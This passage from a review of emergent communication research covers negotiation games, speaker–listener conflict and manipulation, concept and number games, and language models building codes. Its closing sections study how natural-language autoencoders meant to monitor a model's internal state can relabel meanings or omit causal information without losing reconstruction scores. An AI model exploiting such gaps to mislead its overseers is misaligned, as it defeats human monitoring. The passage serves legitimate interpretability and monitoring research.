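Neither player in an ordinary referential game has a reason to mislead the other. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each has its own private values for the items. They take turns making offers until one accepts the other's latest offer. If they run out of turns, both get nothing.

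The agents could have two channels. One showed each agent the other's offers, and the second carried strings of symbols that initially had no meaning. Economists call communication like that on the second channel "cheap talk". *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* explains that such messages carry no penalty, commit the sender to nothing and need not be true.

Selfish agents earned only the value of their own items, while "prosocial" agents each earned the combined value of both agents' items, so their interests coincided. The table shows the average combined value as a share of the highest possible.

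| Agents | No communication | Symbols only | Symbols and visible offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% | 92% |

Prosocial agents used the symbols to reveal what they wanted. In one game, the pool held four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. The first agent valued the strawberry at 9 and the second at 10. The first agent planned to keep the strawberry but gave it up after receiving the second agent's message, which raised their combined total from 72 to 73.

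The gain from talking was only four percentage points, because prosocial agents did well even in silence. A classifier gave better evidence that the messages carried information. Using the messages, it identified 81% of the second agent's values and 26% of the first agent's, compared with 20% for guessing. The second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener, although the rules allowed both to talk.

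Selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol, and when symbols were their only channel, they randomly alternated in claiming everything. An agent that could gain by exaggerating its values would do so, and the other would learn to ignore it. The first would then have no reason to vary its messages, so the result is complete pooling, as in Lewis's game.

Cao and colleagues conclude that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. They add that the selfish agents had no memory of earlier games, so they could not punish a partner for lying. Agents that met repeatedly might have had more reason to be honest.

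### How much conflict communication survives

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) varies the amount of conflict between the "selfish" and "prosocial" extremes. In its game, the speaker and the listener each have a point on a circle that they want the listener to choose. The angle between the two points sets the degree of conflict, from 0°, where they want the same thing, to 180°, where they want opposite things.

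A rough calculation suggests that full honesty benefits the speaker only if the two players' targets are less than 90° apart. Suppose each player's loss is the distance, in degrees, between its own target and the point the listener chooses. A listener that knows nothing will choose a point that is, on average, 90° from the speaker's target. A listener that learns everything will choose its own target, so the speaker's loss will equal the angle between the two targets.

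In the experiments, the agents' messages gradually carried less information as the angle grew, and almost none at 120°. Standard learning methods can therefore produce communication between agents whose interests partly conflict. This result differs from the prediction Cao and colleagues drew from economic theory, that communication would disappear once interests diverged by any finite amount.

Conflict also makes communication harder to measure. A message can change the listener's behaviour in a way that benefits the speaker and harms the listener. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation, as distinct from communication. The causal influence measure described earlier would count both, because it records whether a message changes the listener's action but not who gains.

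Noukhovitch and colleagues also returned to the negotiation game. They could not reproduce the earlier result for the symbol channel. But when they changed the rule for ending a game so that both agents could benefit from talking, selfish agents did learn to communicate. Cao and colleagues' selfish agents therefore failed to communicate partly because of the rules of that game.

In *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that making pairs of agents compete with other pairs improved both their accuracy and the compositionality of their codes. Noukhovitch and colleagues object that this setup involves no real conflict of interest in communication, since the speaker and its listener are on the same team.

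Conflict between speaker and listener mainly affects whether a code emerges at all, partly because training is difficult and partly because a speaker that loses by being understood has no incentive to be clear. These experiments give little evidence about whether a code that survives some conflict is structured differently from one that fully cooperative agents develop.

### Partial conflict, exchangeable roles and chosen addressees

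In *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems*, a plan for doctoral research, Peters (2025) calls for more games with partly shared goals and argues that full cooperation often leads to oversimplified codes that fit one narrow task. Peters also wants agents to swap roles, so that they develop shared conventions, and to choose whom they address, so that they have to work out who needs to know what. Peters wants all this studied in populations, not just pairs.

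Peters also wants a better test of listening. Causal influence rewards agents for following orders, whereas people weigh what they hear and sometimes reject it. That ability matters most when the speaker may have reasons to mislead.

The evidence for these proposals is mixed. When agents exchanged roles, the ten in Toquebiau and colleagues' study developed a shared code, but the two in the tools game did not. Choosing whom to address is useful only if an agent can tell others apart, and Cao and colleagues found that that ability can help it exploit them. They trained a selfish agent in a community of nine selfish agents and one prosocial agent. When the agents made visible offers, name tags raised the selfish agent's reward against the prosocial one from 81% to 96% of its maximum. Prosocial agents, however, developed a useful code in only one of the conditions tested, which had no name tags.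 Cao and colleagues suspect that name tags let prosocial agents recognise each other and ignore the messages.

### Why single objects need only "and"

The remaining restriction is that a message only has to identify one object. A speaker can single out a red square by saying that it is both red and square. "Red or blue" is also true of the red square, but it never excludes more distractors than "red" does. "Not blue" might be enough, but "red" excludes at least as many distractors. A speaker with a word for each attribute value therefore never needs "or" or "not".

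This changes if the listener has to pick out several targets at once. The four-object world has 14 possible sets of targets, leaving out the empty set and the set of all four.

| Targets | Number of sets | Example of a description |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 4 | "Red and square" |
| Two objects that share a colour or shape | 4 | "Blue" |
| Two objects with nothing in common | 2 | "Red circle or blue square" |
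| Three objects | 4 | "Not the red circle" |

Single targets also make meanings harder to establish. If the speaker sends *b* for a blue circle, *b* could mean "blue" or "blue circle". Lazaridou and colleagues could tell that some of their agents named only colours, because the agents used the same message for every shape. Denamganaï's claim that a single-target game "can never test" which of these a message means is therefore slightly too strong. But the experimenter cannot set "blue" alone as the meaning to communicate, because every blue object also has a shape.

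### Referring to sets and concepts

Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, compared three games that used images of shapes in six colours and five forms. Each game had ten targets and ten distractors, and the listener judged each image separately.

- In the reference game, the ten targets were copies of one image, such as a particular red triangle.
- In the set game, the targets were different images that fitted one concept, and both players saw the same images.
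- In the concept game, the speaker and the listener saw different images that fitted the same concept.

The set and concept games used 312 concepts, including "blue" and "blue or rectangle". The table shows the results; chance accuracy is 50%. "Variation" is the entropy of the messages for a given concept, which is lower when the speaker describes that concept more consistently. "Match" is how closely messages correspond to concepts, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1.

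| Game | Accuracy, familiar concepts | Accuracy, new concepts | Variation | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 97% | 98% | 7.3 | 0.04 |
| Set | 92% | 87% | 3.9 | 0.59 |
| Concept | 88% | 75% | 2.4 | 0.66 |

In the reference game, the speaker used very different messages for different images of red triangles, yet the listener was almost always right. In the concept game, the speaker usually sent the same message for any set of red triangles. Topographic similarity was also higher in the set and concept games than in the reference game. The pattern was the same with photographs of birds, although the match between messages and species reached only 0.26.

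The number of targets seems to matter in itself. As Mu and Goodman added targets to the concept game with shapes, topographic similarity rose (a correlation of 0.75). A likely reason is that the speaker's network averages its vectors for the targets, which blurs details such as position, as in Carmeli and colleagues' method. The games also used different numbers of concepts (30 in the reference game), so the use of sets may not explain the whole gap in the table.

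Agents trained on sets or concepts could also play the reference game, but agents trained on single images did poorly with sets. Talking about sets therefore made the task harder and also changed the code. Accuracy fell, but messages became much more consistent.

### Words like "not"

Function words such as "not" and "or" don't name properties of objects, so "not red" cannot be the overlap of things that are "not" and things that are red. A code that uses function words is therefore more than trivially compositional by the definition given earlier. Steinert-Threlkeld's theoretical result, mentioned earlier, explains why such words are unlikely to appear in an ordinary referential game with fixed-length messages.

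Mu and Goodman's concepts give agents a use for function words. With six colours, a speaker can say "not red" instead of listing the other five. The speaker also had 14 symbols, exactly enough for one per colour, shape and logical word ("and", "or" and "not") in the researchers' own descriptions of the concepts.

A consistent message for "not red" could still be a holistic name. Fourteen symbols give 537,824 messages of length five, far more than the agents would need to name each of the 312 concepts separately. The 75% to 87% accuracy on new concepts suggests that the agents reused something they had learned, but it doesn't show that any symbol meant "not", because it could also come from messages that capture roughly what the targets look like.

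### Number

The word "three", like "not red", can describe a group without naming any object in it. Agents in earlier games developed symbols for small quantities. In *Math Takes Two*, Cooper and Cooper (2026) ask whether agents can invent a number system that extends to quantities they have never seen.

In one benchmark, the speaker sees a picture of objects, alone or arranged in rows and columns, and sends a message of up to eight characters from an alphabet of eight. The listener must choose the matching picture from four. The agents first develop a code with a few kinds of object and small numbers. They then get 100 practice questions with new objects and larger numbers, followed by a test with further new ones and no feedback. The rules exclude models trained on human language or mathematics.

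Ten pairs of people also took a shorter version. The table compares their test results with those of the model with the best overall score.

| Test questions | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | 72% |
| With a new kind of object | 84% | 56% |
| With a new number | 73% | 69% |
| With both | 69% | 38% |

People did better than the model mainly on new objects. For new numbers, the percentages are consistent with people getting 19 of 26 questions right and the model 18. Some pairs of people had also agreed in advance on codes for things they had not yet seen.

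The comparison doesn't show how people would invent numbers, since the participants already knew how to count and the eight characters included 0, 1, 2, + and \*. The model compressed the picture into symbols, rebuilt it and compared the result with the four options, as in a reconstruction game, rather than working as a pair of independent agents. Cooper and Cooper acknowledge that a system could score well by matching pixels, without any reusable symbols for quantities. The scores therefore show that the task is hard for such models, but they don't show whether the need to communicate larger numbers changed the models' code.

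## Referential games played by models that already know a language

The rules of Cooper and Cooper's number game exclude models trained on human language, but other researchers choose such models as players. A language model already has words for colours, shapes and numbers and has learned to combine them, so it starts close to where agents trained from scratch are supposed to end up.

This is why Bailey and colleagues think only experiments with agents trained from scratch truly test where structure comes from. But they accept that language models are useful for studying how a language changes with use and over generations.

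### Language models with an invented vocabulary

Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), in *Searching for Structure*, tested what language models do with a vocabulary that has no structure at first. Each of the 27 objects showed one, two or three copies of one of three shapes, in one of three colours. A program gave the objects random made-up names such as *watopo* and *nafa*. Two copies of Llama 3 70B then played a referential game with four candidates, using 15 of the objects.

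Each player's prompt listed its current vocabulary, and the models' weights never changed. When a player named an object, the program left that object out of the list, so the player had to form a word by analogy with the words for the other 14. The new word then replaced the old one.

The pairs won about 70% of rounds at first and about 75% later, compared with 25% for guessing. Topographic similarity rose from round to round, and players with more structured vocabularies named the 12 remaining objects more consistently. In the most structured vocabulary, *pepi* at the end of a word meant two copies, and *ginu* at the beginning meant a particular shape. But the words had largely stopped distinguishing colours, so two blue, two orange and two green copies of that shape were all called *ginupepi*.

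In this game, a listener that receives only the target's shape and number, not its colour, will win about 89% of rounds if the program draws the three distractors at random from the other 26 objects. On average, players ended with only 62% as many different words as there were objects.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that language models may have a bias towards structure, but the procedure could also explain the structure they found. A player never saw its own earlier word for the object it had to name, so an arbitrary word was unlikely to survive. Every turn worked like the bottleneck in iterated learning, and some of the structure might have appeared even if the players had never communicated.

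Kouwenhoven and colleagues also ran six chains of eight generations, each time passing on the most structured vocabulary. Later generations reproduced their words much more accurately, but topographic similarity did not rise significantly, the words grew longer, and the share of distinct words fell from 71% to 52%. The researchers attribute this to the lack of pressure on memory, since the whole vocabulary fits easily in the prompt.

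### People and models in the same game

Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, had 15 pairs of people play the same game and paired another 15 people with the model. People found the vocabulary much harder to learn. After two rounds of study, those in the human pairs reproduced 10% of the words exactly, compared with 45% for the models, which had the words in their prompts. But the human pairs improved from 52% success in the first round of communication to 80% in the fourth. They also kept more distinctions, using 84% as many different words as there were objects, and their words were shorter. Some people used repetition to express number, as in *pufepufe* for two green shapes.

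The human-model pairs reached 66%. The experimenters told all participants that their partner was human, and 9 of the 15 who played with the model believed it. These pairs' vocabularies were closer to the human pairs' than to the models' in word length and number of different words.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was the more flexible partner. This is plausible, but if the scores combine both players' words, half of those words came from a person, which would bring the result closer to the human one even if the model had not adapted.

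They also point out that the prompt made the task easier. The prompt described each object with English words for its attributes, and the model's tokeniser, which splits text into units, divided the invented names into reusable pieces. The model only had to match these pieces to the attributes. The experimenters had already separated colour, shape and number, as in games with symbolic input.

### A code written into two prompts

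In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) used GLM-5 as the speaker and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the listener. Each object was a string of four letters from a set of eight, and each message had 12 symbols from a set of two, so there were 4,096 possible objects and 4,096 possible messages. The listener chose among eight candidates.

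The models' weights stayed fixed, and the players learned through changes to their prompts:

1. The players play a series of rounds. Each player's prompt contains a record of its last 19 rounds, including whether the listener chose correctly.
2. A third model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads some of one player's rounds and rewrites that player's instructions.
3. The program keeps the new instructions if they improve the score on a separate set of objects.
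4. The program repeats this for the other player, without revealing the first player's instructions.

The table shows success on 99 objects that the players had not encountered before.

| Instructions | Without the record of recent rounds | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 25% |
| Rewritten | 45% | 89% |

The pair that had scored 89% still won 91% of rounds after the researchers removed the record, so the instructions themselves contained the code. Guessing would win 12.5%, but a better comparison is 59%, which a listener can achieve by matching patterns of repetition without knowing what any symbol means. For example, if two blocks of the message are identical, the object probably repeats a letter in the corresponding places.

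Both players' instructions contained the same code. It numbers the letters from 0 to 7 in the order the game lists them, then writes each number in binary, with *g* for 0 and *m* for 1. The letters in *zjvx* are numbers 1, 5, 3 and 7, so the message is *ggm mgm gmm mmm*.

Anyone familiar with binary numbers might suggest this code. In Lewis's theory, conventions can begin because some choices seem more natural than others, and the models' earlier training probably made one choice seem natural here. The same third model also rewrote both players' instructions, so the players shared a source of ideas even though their models came from different companies.

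This code no longer fits in a harder version of the game, which has 216 objects, each with three letters from a set of six, and 256 messages of eight binary symbols. Every object can have its own message, but a separate block of three symbols for each letter would require nine symbols. One code that fits treats each object as a number in base six and writes that number in binary. If *k* is 3, *b* is 5 and *q* is 4, then *kbq* is 3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142, or 10001110. This code follows a simple rule, yet its topographic similarity is only 0.18, because changing one letter can change symbols throughout the message.

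With the original training procedure, the players won at most 11% of rounds with 20 candidates. The listener won 97% of rounds when the researchers gave it the speaker's rule, so it could use the rule but had not discovered it. Anand and colleagues then penalised the speaker for reusing messages, kept successful rounds in the listener's record for longer, and trained the speaker first. The speaker settled on the base-six code in four of seven attempts.

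Even then, the listener learned the whole rule in only one of ten runs, which reached 88% success on new objects. The other nine averaged 14%. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the listener's instructions instead of Claude Opus 4.8, all four runs succeeded, with an average of 87%. The players were the same, so the outcome depended heavily on whether the model rewriting the instructions identified the rule. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show how much of the structure comes from what the models had already learned.

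### How well the from-scratch argument holds

These experiments largely support Bailey and colleagues. The players could use binary notation, arithmetic and English names for attributes, so their codes cannot show why a learner without such knowledge would start building messages from parts.

However, prior knowledge of language does not guarantee a structured code. The Llama models could easily have named shape, colour and number, but many of them ended up with ambiguous words. Researchers can also keep the model the same and change one condition. Keeping successful rounds in the DeepSeek listener's record raised its success rate from 9% to 15% in one comparison and from 6% to 10% in another. Such comparisons, like Kirby's experiments with people, show only how a condition affects players that already know a language.

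Agents trained from scratch also have biases. Their networks tend to give similar objects similar messages even before training, and a list of attributes already specifies which properties to separate. Training from scratch is necessary for studying how structure arises without prior language, but it isn't sufficient, because these other sources of structure remain.

### Shorter descriptions of pictures

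Pretrained models are better suited to studying how a convention adapts to a task. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models that process both images and text can describe pictures more concisely than ordinary language does. Both players saw the same ten pictures, and the speaker had to describe one of them within a length limit. In one condition the speaker used ordinary language, and in the other it was instructed to invent a concise language for those ten pictures.

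GPT-4o players found the right flag 89% of the time using an invented language and 79% using ordinary language when descriptions were about ten characters long. Each figure is based on 300 rounds, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Players also did better with invented languages on photographs of everyday scenes, at every length tested. A listener that was not told the speaker was using an invented language scored 10 to 15 percentage points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points lower on CLEVR's coloured solids.

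GPT-4o also made up words without being told to, but only when it was limited to a single word. Under that limit, 14% of its words for photographs and 64% of its words for CLEVR scenes were new. Some, such as *Surfdog* and *Laptopcat*, combined English words, while others, such as *Varok*, had no obvious origin.

The invented languages are conventions in a weaker sense than Lewis's. The speaker wrote its vocabulary in advance, and in one version of the experiment it gave this vocabulary to the listener, so the players could make the kind of explicit agreement that Quine said the first speakers could not have made. Except for the single made-up words, the results show that a model can design a concise code when asked, but not that a need for brevity would lead it to do so.

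### Being understood as a reward

Children get feedback from whether other people understand them. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, tried to train language models with a similar signal. The speaker reads a passage and summarizes it. The listener, a trained model whose weights are fixed, answers a question about the passage using only the summary. The speaker's reward depends on how closely the answer matches the correct one.

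The researchers first tried this with a speaker trained on only 70 million tokens of text. Its reward did not increase in any of four runs, and its summaries soon became nonsense. A fully pretrained speaker did earn higher rewards, but its summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70% of it. When the researchers penalised length heavily, the speaker left out words like "the" and "of". Agents trained from scratch likewise have little reason to be brief unless they are penalised for length.

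Grammar did not improve in any condition. One possible explanation is that the listener can understand broken English, so the speaker has little reason to avoid it. In an earlier check, Stöpler and colleagues removed common function words from the original passages, and the listener's answers became only slightly worse. Training also lasted only 240 steps, so the result does not rule out a benefit from longer training.

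The same kind of reward can improve how well a speaker refers to things. In the game in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (Tang, Mao and Suhr, 2024), the speaker and listener see a room from different positions, and the speaker has to describe the location of one of three balls. Training on fewer than 200 descriptions, together with the listeners' choices, raised a pretrained speaker's success with human listeners from 58.9% to as much as 69.3%. Pairs of people reached 87.6%. Here the reward directly measured the skill the researchers wanted to improve, whereas Stöpler and colleagues hoped that rewarding a speaker for being understood would improve its grammar.

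### Describing a model's internal state

A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models, a speaker and a listener, that play a reconstruction game about a third. As the third model processes text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent its internal state. The speaker describes one activation in English, and the listener tries to rebuild the activation from the description. These descriptions are meant to help people monitor what the third model is doing.

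Researchers usually evaluate such a system by how well the listener rebuilds the activation. Denamganaï proves that this score cannot show whether an outside reader would understand the descriptions correctly. If S is the speaker, L the listener and h the activation, training minimises the average of

1 − cos(L(S(h)), h),

where the cosine is 1 if the rebuilt list points in exactly the same direction as the original.

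Suppose the speaker now writes "copyright" wherever it would have written "trademark", and vice versa. The listener swaps the two words back before rebuilding the activation. If σ stands for the swap, the new result is

L(σ⁻¹(σ(S(h)))) = L(S(h)).

The rebuilt activation and every score based on it stay exactly the same, but someone who reads the description will think a conversation about trademarks was about copyright. The same argument applies to any consistent relabelling. Likewise, if the sexton and Revere swapped the meanings of their signals, an outsider who knew only the old code would prepare the wrong defence.

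Bailey and colleagues argue that agents trained to cooperate have to be informative and truthful. The proof shows that messages only have to be informative to the partner, which limits this argument. Observers are less likely to be misled when agents are trained from scratch, because they have no reason to assume a meaning for a message like *bc*. When the messages are English words, readers naturally assume the usual meanings.

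The proof does not show that training leads to misleading descriptions. Real autoencoders start from descriptions in ordinary English, and this may help them keep the usual meanings. But in an experiment by Zhang and Turner, cited by Denamganaï, an autoencoder that started from implausible descriptions still accounted for 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a standard one. Only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

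Denamganaï also tested the descriptions directly, on 96 conversations with the model Qwen2.5-7B. A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation, then altered one or two claims in each account to make false versions. Another language model, the judge, had to identify the true account using either the autoencoder's description or, for comparison, the transcript. In an easier test, the alternatives were accounts of other conversations.

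A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Since a judge may do better than chance just by comparing the accounts, the baseline uses a description or transcript from an unrelated conversation. The gain is the improvement over the baseline when the judge has the right evidence, divided by the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. For the descriptions, this is (0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563), or 12%.

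| What the judge read | Score, accounts of other conversations | Score, altered accounts | Baseline, altered accounts | Gain, altered accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder's description | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12% |
| Transcript | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |

The descriptions usually identified the conversation but barely helped the judge tell a true account from a similar false one. For a second model, Gemma-3-12B, the gain was 26%. An agent that names only colours has a similar problem when the distractors share the target's colour. A reconstruction game has no distractors, so the speaker gets no direct reward for ruling out similar but wrong alternatives. Denamganaï predicted the result on these grounds but did not prove that the training objective causes it, leaving that to later work.

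The objective may not be the whole explanation. A simple classifier that used the activations directly gained only 17% on the altered accounts, so the relevant details may have been missing from the activations or hard to extract. Two other methods of turning activations into text, neither trained on reconstruction, gained only 19% and at most 7%. A private code between speaker and listener is also an unlikely cause, because the listener from Gemma's autoencoder could use Qwen's descriptions about as well as Qwen's own listener could. In the opposite direction, however, Gemma's own listener had an advantage on accounts in their original wording.

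A further test shows more clearly that the descriptions can leave out information present in the activations. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Denamganaï also asked the same questions without the hint to establish whether it had caused the answer. A simple classifier could detect from the activation whether it had. But the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges that relied on them gained at most 8%.
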